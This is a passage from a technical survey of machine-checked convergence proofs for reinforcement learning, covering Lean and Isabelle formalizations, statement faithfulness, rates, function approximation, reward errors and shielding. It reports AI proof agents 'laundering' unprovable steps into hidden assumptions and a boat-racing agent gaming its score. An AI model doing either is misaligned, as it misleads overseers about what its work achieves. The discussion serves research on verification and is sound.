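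*ProofPatch* (Che, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a reviewing tool that works on this complete statement instead of the source text. In its main example, five theorems depend on a function that moves a number into an interval. Someone rewrites the function so that it gives different results on empty intervals. Every proof still compiles and the theorems' text stays the same, but the theorems are now about a different function.

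Lean's conventions for undefined expressions can also make a proved theorem misleading. Mathlib gives the value 0 to an infinite sum that doesn't converge. If someone defined a policy's value by such a sum and allowed γ = 1, both "always stay" and "always go" would have value 0 in the running example, and Lean would accept a proof that both are optimal. Wei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) met the same problem with integrals in *Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory*, because Mathlib also assigns a value to the integral of a non-integrable function. They added an explicit integrability condition to one of their definitions.

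In Zhang's TD theorem, the limit is $w^*=-M^{-1}c$, and Mathlib defines the inverse of a singular matrix as zero. Suppose the feature with values 1 in A and 2 in B appeared twice in the modified example, where B sometimes leads back to A. Then $M$ would be singular and the formal $w^*$ would be zero, but weights that start at zero would converge to about 4.0 each. The theorem would therefore be false without the assumption of full column rank, and the kernel would have rejected any attempted proof. The kernel often catches errors this way when a theorem connects two separately defined objects, here the update rule and its limit, but it can't catch an error that affects both, such as a wrong reward function.

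The limit in the Q-learning theorem is named "optimal_q". Zhang's paper describes this table both as the action values of an optimal policy and as the fixed point of the Bellman optimality operator, so a reader has to open the Lean definition to see which one it uses. Zhang's list of main results for the Lean package includes no theorem stating that the two are equal. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz proved the corresponding fact for state values, but in Isabelle.

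### Sequences instead of programs

Zhang's theorems are about sequences of estimates, not programs. Each theorem applies to any sequence that starts from the given initial values and in which each later entry follows from the previous one by the update rule. Exactly one such sequence exists for every stream of data, so these two assumptions cause no mathematical problem. But the sequence consists of exact real numbers, so a program that rounds doesn't produce it.

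Suppose the table is already correct in the modified example with ν = 0.8. A successful attempt at "go" in A should raise its entry of 15.82 by 0.40 times the step size, and a failed attempt should lower it by 1.58 times the step size. A program using 32-bit floating-point numbers can only change this entry in multiples of about $10^{-6}$. After about 25 million steps, the increases would round to zero while the decreases still counted, so the entry would begin to drift downwards. The verified solvers for known MDPs have refinement proofs that rule out such mismatches between the algorithm and the program, although the parsers and compilers around them are unverified, whereas Zhang's learning algorithms have no such proof.

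### Hypotheses that nothing satisfies

A theorem is vacuous if its assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion then follows from them. Suppose a theorem about Q-learning assumed that the chain is irreducible and that the agent can never leave state B. No MDP with states A and B satisfies both assumptions, so Lean would accept a proof that the Q-table converges to all zeros, or to anything else.

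An example that satisfies a theorem's assumptions shows that the theorem is not vacuous. Vajjha and colleagues proved that their turtle grid belongs to CertRL's type of MDPs, so theorems about all members of that type apply to at least one. The modified example satisfies the assumptions of Zhang's theorem on paper, but the package's list of main results includes no concrete MDP. Leanpub's *Appendix A*, which describes a self-published Lean development on actor-critic learning, argues that its two-state and three-state models need no Lean code of their own because the theorems cover every finite state space. That is reasonable if finiteness is the only assumption, but any further assumption still needs checking for each model.

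One example that satisfies a theorem's hypotheses may not be enough to show that the theorem is useful. The hypotheses in the printed version of Chevallier's Dvoretzky theorem force the noise to be zero. A process without noise satisfies them, so the theorem isn't vacuous, but it is useless for learning from samples. The example should therefore resemble the intended application, which here means a process with nonzero noise.

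Software can find some of these problems. Che and colleagues replace a theorem's conclusion with "false" and try to prove the result. If they succeed, the hypotheses contradict each other. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a similar way to test a finished proof, by replacing the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary one and checking whether the old proof still compiles. A machine-written theorem about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals motivated this test. A translation of the Lean statement back into ordinary language had seemed faithful, but a review of the proof showed that two hypotheses contradicted each other.

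Che and colleagues' tool can also test the effect of dropping a hypothesis. If Zhang's Q-learning theorem didn't require irreducibility, the original running example, in which B never leads back to A, would be a counterexample. Dropping aperiodicity would break Zhang's proof, but the theorem might still be true. Che and colleagues report these two outcomes differently, because a hypothesis that one proof needs may be unnecessary for the theorem.

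### Axioms and the kernel

An axiom is a statement that the proof assistant accepts without proof. CertRL relies on two principles beyond Coq's basic rules. The closedness proofs for coinduction use classical reasoning, which treats every statement as either true or false. Under the second principle, functional extensionality, two functions are equal if they agree on every input. Without it, one could prove that a value function and its image under the Bellman operator agree in states A and B, but not that they are the same function. Mathematicians use both principles routinely, so relying on them is no reason to doubt the convergence theorem.

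Lean has three standard axioms, which together imply both principles. Its placeholder for a missing proof, "sorry", acts as an extra axiom that can prove anything. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, so a reader can quickly detect a "sorry" or a nonstandard axiom.

The kernel can also have bugs. In July 2026, Lean (2026) fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol. It let a malicious program running alongside the kernel get a false proof accepted. Six days later, Lean (2026) fixed another bug, discovered by Ramana Kumar, which also worked against Comparator, the recommended tool for checking untrusted proofs. According to Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Kumar used a kernel bug to "refute" the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem about whole numbers, and Nanoda, an independent checker, also accepted the false proof. Researchers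 have found similar bugs in Isabelle.

The two July bugs required code written to deceive the kernel, so they give little reason to doubt Zhang's theorems. Rechecking the proofs on a corrected version would remove most of the remaining doubt. In a discussion on the Lean community's chat, Rute and Hernández (2025) distinguish such tricks from a theorem that doesn't state what people claim it does. Improving the kernel would not help with the second problem.

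### Errors in published convergence proofs

Informal proofs have a worse record. The mistakes Zhang lists, mentioned in the first section, come from the theory around Q-learning. The 2012 erratum, by Thomas Degris, Martha White and Richard Sutton, concerns off-policy actor-critic learning, which improves a policy and its value estimates using data from a different policy. The pseudoproof was about average-reward learning, which has no discount factor and where the usual contraction proof does not apply. The gap is in Vivek Borkar's textbook on stochastic approximation.

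Zhang adds that experts know of other, undocumented gaps. Zhang's examples and the steps missing from Puterman's textbook show that peer review and years of use don't reliably catch errors in this field. Zhang chose the examples to illustrate the problem, so they don't show how common the errors are.

### The missing assumption in an actor-critic theorem

Neuroscientists use actor-critic learning to model how the brain works out which past actions led to a reward, and they usually cite a convergence theorem from the mathematical literature. *Machine-checked refutation of a convergence theorem in dopamine-dependent credit assignment with Kairos* (Yang, 2026) reports that one widely cited theorem is false as usually stated. The usual statement omits the assumption that the estimates stay bounded, and without it learning can diverge. Kairos is a system of several AI agents that checks scientific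 claims by formal proof, randomized tests and simulation.

A simple recursion shows why boundedness matters. Take

$$w_{n+1}=w_n-\alpha_n w_n^3,\qquad \alpha_n=\frac1{n+1}$$

The corresponding differential equation is $dw/dt=-w^3$, and all its solutions go to zero. The step sizes also satisfy the Robbins-Monro condition. Yet from $w_0=2$ the recursion gives −6, then 102, then −353,634, and its magnitude keeps growing. The early steps are too large for the recursion to follow the differential equation. If the $w_n$ stayed bounded, the shrinking step sizes would eventually become small enough for the recursion to converge. Standard theorems also limit how fast the update can grow, which excludes this example, so it illustrates the boundedness assumption without refuting any published theorem.

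*A Convergence Result for Regularized Actor-Critic Methods* (2019) uses two separate theorems for this. One proves convergence for estimates that stay bounded with probability 1. The other gives a test for boundedness based on how the average update $h$ behaves far from the origin:

$$h_\infty(w)=\lim_{K\to\infty}\frac{h(Kw)}{K}$$

Roughly, the estimates stay bounded if solutions of the differential equation $dw/dt=h_\infty(w)$ go to zero from every starting point. For linear TD, $h(w)=Mw+c$. The constant $c$ disappears in the limit, leaving $h_\infty(w)=Mw$, and the sign condition on $M$ from the previous section makes solutions go to zero. For the cubic recursion, $h(Kw)/K=-K^2w^3$ has no finite limit, so the test doesn't apply. Someone who repeats only the first theorem can easily leave out its condition. Zhang's theorems don't need a boundedness assumption because the Lyapunov argument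 controls the size of the estimates.

Yang's Lean development includes 12 theorems with complete proofs, two that hold "modulo" stated axioms, and three intentional counterexamples to the faulty convergence theorem. The axioms are results from stochastic approximation. As with the OFUL regret bound, Lean has checked only that the two theorems follow from their axioms. Yang says that a companion library proves the axioms, so a reader has to check that it does and that its versions match the axioms exactly, including every hypothesis. If the faulty theorem had been one of the axioms, Lean could have derived a contradiction from it and a counterexample, and then proved any statement.

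A counterexample needs less trust in one respect, since it can't be vacuous. But it refutes only the formal statement in the file. Lean can't show whether neuroscientists rely on that version, which has to be checked in the literature.

### Proofs written with language models

Zhang completed his project in three months of part-time work, starting with no knowledge of Lean. He used Gemini and ChatGPT as tutors and to search Mathlib, and they proved some small lemmas in one attempt. But in November 2025 he judged that language models could not have done the project alone or with little help. They often made things up and were mostly good at proving statements that were already formal. In his view, they could not yet reliably write those statements or design an extensible framework. He also pointed to Gauss, an AI agent that had formalized the strong prime number theorem by building on earlier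 human work and following an 83-page plan that people wrote and revised several times.

AI models have since taken over much more of the proving. *AI4SLT* (Zhang, Lee and Liu, 2026) describes a Lean library for statistical learning theory for which people designed the proof strategies and AI agents wrote the proofs. Wei and colleagues used a team of AI agents to plan, write and review a library of asymptotic statistics, which people then audited. Lean lists among the events of July 2026 a proof of 1.2 million lines, written with human involvement. The blog post *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* reports that a mathematician received a 12-page counterexample found by an AI model that same month. He refused to read it and asked for a Lean version, and four hours later a colleague reported that another model had formalized it.

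Zhang's doubts about proof writing therefore look out of date, although none of these projects repeated his work on Q-learning without him. His doubts about statements have held up better. Che and colleagues cite a test on 227 graduate-level statements in which an agent based on GPT-5.2 produced Lean code that compiled in 87.2% of cases but expressed the intended statement in only 57.7%. About one in three of the statements that compiled was therefore wrong. Newer models may do better, but successful compilation doesn't establish that the code expresses the intended statement.

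*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) shows how a formal statement can differ from the intended theorem, using the theorem that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One plausible Lean version forgets to exclude the empty set and is false. Another is trivially true and unrelated to the theorem. A failed proof may expose the first mistake, but an automatic prover would prove the second version without exposing the error. A similar mistake in this field would be to prove that every state has a policy that is optimal from that state, when the intended theorem is that one policy is optimal from all states.

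Agents can also change a statement to make it easier to prove. Wei and colleagues call it hypothesis laundering when an agent turns a step it can't prove into an extra assumption of the theorem, and definition drift when it hides the assumption in a definition. An agent stuck on Zhang's 1,000-line identity for conditional expectations could assume the identity. The theorem would compile without any "sorry", but anyone using it would have to prove the identity, which is the hardest part. *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science* (2026) lists 13 types of unfaithful formalization from one project. Its rule is to undo a theorem with the wrong statement, even if it has been proved, and to keep a faithful statement even if its proof is still missing.

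To prevent this, Wei and colleagues compare every assumption with the source textbook. Only two of their seven checks are fully mechanical. The others, including the check that the main assumptions can all be true at once, depend on judgement. An AI agent makes most of these judgements and refers disputed assumptions to a person, so part of the review relies on a language model.

Where models can already write the proofs, reviewing the theorem statements seems to have become the scarcer work. This is an inference from how these projects spend their effort, since none of them measures the hours people spend on each task. For Q-learning, the review is fairly easy because the theorem is in textbooks and many people know it. A new algorithm has no such reference, so a reviewer has to decide what the correct theorem is before checking whether the Lean version matches it.

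## What the theorems say about a learning agent

Most of the machine-checked results concern planning in a known MDP. Only Zhang's two theorems are about an agent that learns from its own experience. The Coq proof of Dvoretzky's theorem by Vajjha, Trager and colleagues (2022) and Chevallier's Isabelle counterpart concern a sequence of random numbers, so they have no states or policies.

| Result | Algorithm | State space | Model known | Policies | Convergence | Program covered |
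|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CertRL (Coq) | Value and policy iteration | Finite | Yes | Deterministic stationary | Value iteration in the limit; policy iteration never gets worse | No |
| Chevallier and Fleuriot (Isabelle) | Value and policy iteration | Finite | Yes | Stationary | ε-optimal or exact after finitely many rounds | No |
| Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (Isabelle) | Value, Gauss-Seidel, policy and modified policy iteration | Finite | Yes | History-dependent | ε-optimal or exact after finitely many rounds | Yes, with exact fractions |
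| Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (Isabelle) | Approximate policy iteration | Finite, factored | Yes | Decision lists | Not guaranteed; error bound on the result | Yes |
| Kohlen and colleagues (Isabelle) | Interval iteration for reachability | Finite | Yes | Best or worst case over policies | Bounds meet in the limit, in exact arithmetic | Yes, with floating-point numbers |
| Vajjha and colleagues (Coq) | Dvoretzky's theorem | None | – | – | Almost sure | No |
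| Chevallier (Isabelle) | Dvoretzky's theorem | None | – | – | Almost sure, but without noise as printed | No |
| Zhang (Lean) | Q-learning | Finite | No | One fixed behaviour policy | Almost sure, to the optimal action values | No |
| Zhang (Lean) | Linear TD | Finite, with features | No | The fixed policy under evaluation | Almost sure, to the TD fixed point | No |

Every verified program in the table needs the transition probabilities as input. The Lean theorems are the relevant ones for an agent that lacks those probabilities, but the mathematical learner they describe differs from a working one in several ways.

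### Convergence without a deadline

Almost sure convergence constrains only what an agent's estimates do in the limit. Replacing the first billion estimates of a convergent sequence with random numbers would not stop it from converging. A theorem that proves only this kind of convergence therefore doesn't guarantee that the agent's table of estimates is useful at any particular time.

The choice of step sizes alone can cause an enormous delay. Take a single state with one action, which earns 1 and leads back to the same state. With γ = 0.9 the correct value is 10. Nothing here is random, and an update with step size α changes the error as follows:

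$$q+\alpha\,[1+0.9q-q]-10=(1-0.1\alpha)(q-10)$$

With step sizes $1/(t+2)$, starting at $t=0$, the error after $n$ updates is the initial error times

$$\prod_{k=2}^{n+1}\Big(1-\frac{0.1}{k}\Big)\approx1.04\,n^{-0.1}$$

Each further decimal digit therefore takes ten billion times as many updates as the one before. Other step sizes do far better on the same problem:

| Step size | Updates until the error is a tenth | Updates until it is a hundredth |
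|---|---|---|
| $1/(t+2)$ | about 15 billion | about $1.5\times10^{20}$ |
| $1/(t+2)^{0.7}$ | about 1,030 | about 8,170 |
| $1/(1+0.1k)$ for update $k=1,2,\dots$ | 90 | 990 |

At a million updates per second, the step size in the first row takes four hours to reach the first digit and nearly five million years to reach the second. All three step sizes satisfy the Robbins-Monro condition, so Zhang's theorem for independent samples covers them all. His theorem for a single stream excludes $1/(t+2)$ but covers $1/(t+2)^{0.99}$, which still takes about 1.4 billion updates to reach the first digit.

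*Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) derives the general pattern. With steps of $1/k$, the bound on the initial error shrinks only as $k^{-(1-\gamma)}$, so the number of updates needed grows exponentially in $1/(1-\gamma)$. Rescaling the steps by $1-\gamma$, as in the last row above, fixes this because the factors cancel and leave exactly $1/(1+0.1n)$.

Real learners also have to average out noise, which calls for smaller steps. The published bounds show both effects. Li, Cai and colleagues (2021), in *Is Q-Learning Minimax Optimal?*, collect them for a learner that receives a fresh sample for every state-action pair in each round. Suppose the rewards lie between 0 and 1. Write $h=1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 for γ = 0.9. For steps of $1/t^\omega$, the number of samples per pair that suffices for an error of ε is of order

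$$(h^4/\varepsilon^2)^{1/\omega}+h^{1/(1-\omega)}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term comes from noise and the second from the initial error. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, ω = 0.7 gives about 370 million for the first term and 2,200 for the second. At ω = 0.9 the first falls to about 4.6 million, but the second rises to ten billion. The one-state loop has no noise, so its thousand updates at 0.7 correspond to the second term alone.

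With constant or rescaled steps, Li and colleagues improve the bound to order $1/((1-\gamma)^4\varepsilon^2)$ per state-action pair. They also construct an MDP with four states and two actions on which Q-learning needs at least that many rounds, again up to logarithmic factors. The exponent 4 therefore comes from the algorithm rather than from loose proofs. Methods that first estimate the transition probabilities and then plan can achieve an exponent of 3, a difference of a factor of 100 at γ = 0.99. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still lists Li and colleagues' result as the state of the art.

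Li and colleagues attribute the difference to over-estimation caused by the maximum in the update. Suppose two actions are both worth 10, and each estimate is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. The larger estimate is 11 in three cases out of four, so it averages 10.5, and Q-learning passes this excess on to earlier states. With only one action, there is no maximum and Q-learning becomes TD learning, for which they prove an exponent of 3.

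*O(1/n) Convergence Rate for RVI Q-Learning* (2026) studies a version of Q-learning for average-reward problems, which have no discount factor. It proves that the expected squared residual, a measure of how far the table is from solving its Bellman equation, shrinks like $1/n$. The previous rate for this algorithm was about $n^{-1/10}$. But for step sizes of the form $c/(n+K_0)$, the theorem requires $c$ to be at least $256K^2$. Because $K$ depends on the MDP, someone who doesn't know the MDP may not know a suitable $c$.

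No result in the table is a machine-checked proof of any of these rates. Ideally, a checked rate would take the form used in *An Abstract Effective Convergence Theorem for Stochastic Processes* (Neri, Pischke and Powell, 2025), which is a formula for a step after which the error reaches ε again with probability less than λ. That paper's proof uses Ville's inequality, by which the probability that a non-negative supermartingale with current mean $m$ ever reaches $a$ is at most $m/a$.

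This fits the Robbins-Siegmund argument behind the Lean proofs, where $z_n$ measures the squared error and adding all future increases to it gives a supermartingale $R_n$. Once the mean of $R_n$ has fallen to 0.0001, Ville's inequality implies that $z_n$ will stay below 0.01 from then on with probability at least 99%. Neri and colleagues conjecture that a proof assistant containing their theorems could automatically generate convergence rates from suitably formalized proofs.

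Zhang's proof already contains the recursive bound on the mean, at least for independent samples, but it shows only that suitable constants exist, without giving their values. Someone would have to compute those constants to turn the bound into a guarantee after a specific number of steps. For Q-learning, they would depend on how often the learner visits its least-visited state-action pair.

### Agents that act on what they learn

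The learner in Zhang's Q-learning theorem follows a behaviour policy fixed in advance and never uses its table to choose an action. In the modified example, where B sometimes leads back to A, the coin-tossing learner's entries converge to the optimal values of 15.82 and 18.02, but it keeps choosing actions by coin toss, so its average return from A stays at 14.82.

One could stop the run and switch to the greedy policy. In A, "go" is worth about 0.58 more than "stay", so the greedy policy is right once every entry is within 0.29 of its correct value. Convergence implies that almost every run reaches this accuracy, but the theorem gives no way to tell when.

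Deployed agents usually act on their estimates while they are still learning. Always taking the action with the highest entry is risky, because the agent may never try the others. If the modified example starts from a table of zeros and the agent chooses "stay" in ties, the first visit to A raises the entry for "stay" above zero, and the agent never tries "go". It remains in A, and its entry for "stay" approaches 10.

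A common compromise is to pick a random action 10% of the time and the greedy action otherwise. Once the table is accurate, this agent goes from A with probability 0.95 and averages 15.76, which is 0.06 below the optimum. Exploring less over time can remove this loss. Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues proved in 2000 that an agent can explore less and less while still trying every action infinitely often, for example by exploring with probability $1/n$ on the $n$th visit to a state. These probabilities sum to infinity, so exploration never ends.

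The classical theorem of Watkins and Dayan already covers such agents. It requires the step sizes used for each state-action pair to satisfy the Robbins-Monro condition, but places no condition on the behaviour policy itself. The successive observations need not form a continuous sequence, so restarts in A are allowed. Watkins and Dayan remark that no method could be sure of finding an optimal policy under weaker conditions of this kind.

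Visit-count step sizes, which Zhang calls outdated, allow a theorem that is in one respect more general than the one he proved in Lean. The noise in an update has mean zero given the past and the chosen action, whatever rule chose that action. A formal proof based on Dvoretzky's theorem would therefore cover agents that change their behaviour, provided they keep trying every action in every state, though the algorithm would be less familiar.

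For global step sizes, part of Zhang's argument still holds when the policy changes. If the behaviour depends on the table $q$, so do the visit frequencies in his average update. But as long as every frequency stays above some $d_{\min}>0$, the average update multiplies the maximum-norm distance between $q$ and $q^*$ by at most $1-(1-\gamma)d_{\min}$. Zhang cites Liu and colleagues for this result. They call the property a pseudo-contraction because it holds for the distance from $q^*$ but may fail for the distance between two arbitrary tables.

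The treatment of correlated samples relies on a single transition matrix, so it fails when the policy changes. A proof for a changing policy would have to bound how much the matrix changes within each block of steps.

### When estimates need features

Tables are impractical for large problems, but replacing them can destroy convergence altogether. John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy gave a small example in 1996. State A always leads to B, B leads to itself, and there are no rewards, so both values are zero. The estimates are $w$ in A and $2w$ in B, which includes the correct answer, $w=0$. One step of dynamic programming gives the target $2\gamma w$ in both states. Fitting a new weight $w'$ by least squares means minimizing

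$$(w'-2\gamma w)^2+(2w'-2\gamma w)^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad w'=\tfrac{6}{5}\gamma w$$

At γ = 0.9, each round multiplies the weight by 1.08. A weight that starts at 1 exceeds 2,000 after a hundred rounds.

Learning from samples can go wrong in the same way on the original running example. Suppose linear TD evaluates "always go" with the same feature, 1 in A and 2 in B, and half of the updates take place in each state because the experimenter keeps restarting the agent in A. The average change in $w$, before multiplication by the step size, is

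$$\tfrac12\,(0.62w)\cdot1+\tfrac12\,(2-0.2w)\cdot2=2+0.11w$$

This is positive for every $w\ge0$, so on average a weight that starts at zero grows without limit. Shrinking the step sizes only slows the growth, since their sum is still infinite. The mixture of updates is at fault, because a weight of about 11.5 would fit the true values reasonably well.

In this example, the average update becomes unstable when more than about 39% of updates occur in A. Under "always go", A's long-run share of updates is zero. Zhang's linear TD theorem avoids the problem by requiring data from the policy being evaluated, with each state appearing as often as that policy visits it. Restarts change these frequencies, so they can harm a learner that uses features even though they help one that uses a table.

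Some algorithms, notably the gradient TD methods, are designed to learn from data generated by a different policy. Zhang expects the gradient TD methods to be straightforward to formalize in his framework if they do not use eligibility traces, which spread each correction over earlier states. He expects emphatic TD methods, which have the same purpose, to be much harder to formalize unless the traces have a limited length.

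Recent pen-and-paper results for linear Q-learning are more encouraging than its reputation. Sean Meyn proved in 2024 that the weights eventually stay bounded under suitable exploration. *Linear Q-Learning Does Not Diverge in L²* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2025) added a rate at which the weights approach a bounded set in mean square. Its behaviour policy mixes random exploration with a preference for actions with high estimated values, and adjusts the strength of that preference as the weights grow. Boundedness rules out unbounded growth like that in the example above, but it doesn't imply that the weights settle on one value or that the final greedy policy is good. Zhang's Lean framework does not yet cover linear Q-learning.

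Neural networks add a further difficulty because their estimates are not weighted sums of fixed features. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed in 1997 that TD learning with nonlinear function approximation can diverge even when the data come from the policy under evaluation. Convergence theorems do exist for special cases. *Neural Temporal-Difference Learning Converges to Global Optima* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves convergence for very wide two-layer networks, whose behaviour during training stays close to that of a linear model.

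Experiments suggest that the worst cases are uncommon in practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) tested many variants of deep Q-learning on Atari games. Their networks rarely diverged without limit, but value estimates often exceeded any possible return. None of the formal developments in the table includes a theorem about learning with a neural network, so they provide no checked guarantee for deep Q-learning agents like these.

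### Errors in the model and the reward

Even a perfect learner finds the best policy only for the MDP that produces its data and rewards. Suppose the sensor in B reports a reward of 2 per step, but what the designer wants from the agent is worth only 0.5 there. Q-learning with fresh starts in A converges to "always go" just as it did before. Measured by what the designer wants, B is worth 5, so going from A is worth

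$$\frac{0.9\times0.8\times5}{0.82}\approx4.39$$

compared with 10 for staying. More computation makes the result worse here. After a single sweep from zero, value iteration still recommends "stay", and only a better approximation to the recorded reward leads it to recommend "go".

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on a boat-racing game that gave points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, repeatedly catching fire, without finishing the race. It scored on average 20% higher than human players. A convergence proof would not have helped, since the agent was already very good at maximizing its score.

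Small errors in the reward do limited damage. If the recorded reward is never more than δ away from the intended one, then the value of any policy changes by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. Suppose π is optimal for the recorded reward and σ for the intended one. Switching from intended to recorded rewards costs σ at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, π does at least as well as σ on recorded rewards, and switching back costs π at most the same amount again. So π is within

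$$\frac{2\delta}{1-\gamma}$$

of the intended optimum. At γ = 0.9, an error of 0.05 can cost at most 1. In the sensor example δ is 1.5, and the bound of 30 is useless, because no policy can earn less than zero or more than 10 from A.

Errors in the transition probabilities affect planners more directly than learners, because value iteration uses the probabilities it is given, while Q-learning samples transitions from the real environment. An agent that learns in a simulator loses this advantage, since it converges to the best behaviour for the simulated world.

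Some decisions remain optimal despite large errors in the estimated probabilities. If "go" succeeds with probability $p$ instead of 0.8, its value from A is $18p/(0.1+0.9p)$, which exceeds 10 whenever $p>1/9$. An engineer who knows only that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.9 can therefore prove that going is optimal.

An incomplete state description is harder to repair. The theorems assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. If a motor wears out, so that "go" succeeds less often with every attempt, the result of choosing "go" in A also depends on the wear. The samples then no longer come from one fixed MDP, so the convergence theorem does not apply unless the state also records the wear.

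### Keeping the agent safe while it learns

Proofs of convergence don't limit the mistakes an agent makes while learning. Zhang's Q-learning theorem assumes that the agent's chain of state-action pairs is irreducible, so with probability 1 the agent tries every available action in every state infinitely often, including any dangerous ones. An agent that picks a dangerous action with probability 0.01 on each visit to some state has about 4 chances in 100,000 of avoiding it for a thousand visits. If the action destroys the agent, the chain cannot return to its earlier states, so it is not irreducible and the theorem does not apply.

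Shielding constrains an agent's actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2018) uses a safety rule in a formal logic and an abstract model of the environment to construct a program that watches the agent's choices from the first step and corrects only those that would violate the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) uses a proof about a model of the physical system to decide which actions are safe, and monitors whether the real system still behaves like the model.

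Nathan Fulton later co-wrote CertRL, whose convergence proofs are meant to complement such constraints, so that an agent would have both a checked constraint and a checked learning algorithm. The library does not contain a theorem about the two combined.

In theory, convergence proofs and shields combine naturally. If the shield's decisions depend only on the current state and it always leaves at least one action, removing the blocked actions gives another MDP. CertRL's definition of an MDP gives each state its own non-empty type of actions, so it covers the smaller MDP directly. Value iteration then converges to the best policy the shield allows. If the shield's decisions also depend on earlier events, the state must include a record of them.

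If a shield forbids "go" in the modified example, a Q-learning agent that reaches A can never leave. The chain is then no longer irreducible, so Zhang's theorem does not apply to the full MDP. It still applies to A on its own, where the agent will correctly learn that staying is worth 10. Whoever installs a shield therefore has to check again which states the agent can reach and return to. The shield also reduces the value the agent can obtain from A, since going was worth 15.82.

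Chevallier's thesis includes another way of influencing behaviour. He formalized a logic for statements about finite paths, such as "avoid this region until you have reached the goal", and defined a loss function that measures how well a path satisfies such a statement. He proved in Isabelle that the loss is sound with respect to the logic, generated code from the verified definitions and used it to train a neural network in PyTorch. In his experiments the network learned paths both from such constraints and by imitating a demonstrator. The proof covers only the measurement of violations, so training is not guaranteed to remove them, whereas a correct shield would prevent them.

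### The dispute over provable guarantees

Researchers disagree about how far such proofs can help with AI safety in general. Schäffeler and Abdulaziz make a moderate case for them. They argue that a lack of trustworthiness holds back the adoption of AI systems, and that a program that computes a policy for a system such as an autonomous vehicle should come with strong evidence that it is correct. Zhang regards formal verification as the ultimate way to make reinforcement learning theory robust.

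Other researchers want proofs to establish far more. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably Safe Systems* that the only way to guarantee control over powerful AI systems is to build them so that they provably meet human requirements, and expect AI itself to make the verification feasible soon. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) describe a framework with a mathematical model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that proves that the system meets the specification relative to the model.

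Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about systems of symbols with complete rules, and that physics, chemistry and biology do not provide such rules. Even with complete rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the current state of the world, and Dickson doubts that anyone could collect enough of it to derive strong guarantees about AI systems in the real world. Better theorem proving doesn't solve this problem, because the data has to come from measurement.

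Dalrymple and colleagues concede part of the objection by explicitly defining their guarantee relative to a model. Advocates can also reply that the model need not be exact. In the running example, one proof covers every success probability above 1/9, so not knowing the exact probability is no reason to reject it. Verified interval arithmetic similarly gives proven bounds that hold despite rounding.

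The reply works only for errors inside the stated range. Suppose some attempts at "go" that the model counts as successes really lead to a third state, which costs 10 per step forever and so is worth −100. If this happens in a fraction $q$ of all attempts, the value of going falls to

$$\frac{14.4-108q}{0.82}$$

and "stay" becomes the better action once $q$ exceeds about 6%. Allowing for uncertainty about $p$ would not reveal the danger, because the third state is missing from the model. In a warehouse with a few known machines, engineers may be able to list all the outcomes that matter. For a system that talks to millions of people or designs new molecules, Dickson's objection is much harder to answer.

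Convergence theorems only partly fit this framework. The model is the MDP, the verifier is the proof assistant, and the specification is that the estimates eventually become correct. A safety case for an agent would normally need a different specification, such as a limit on the probability of harm during the first year of operation. Kohlen and colleagues' verified bounds on the probability of reaching a bad state are closer to this than the Q-learning theorem is, but they apply only to systems whose transition probabilities are known.
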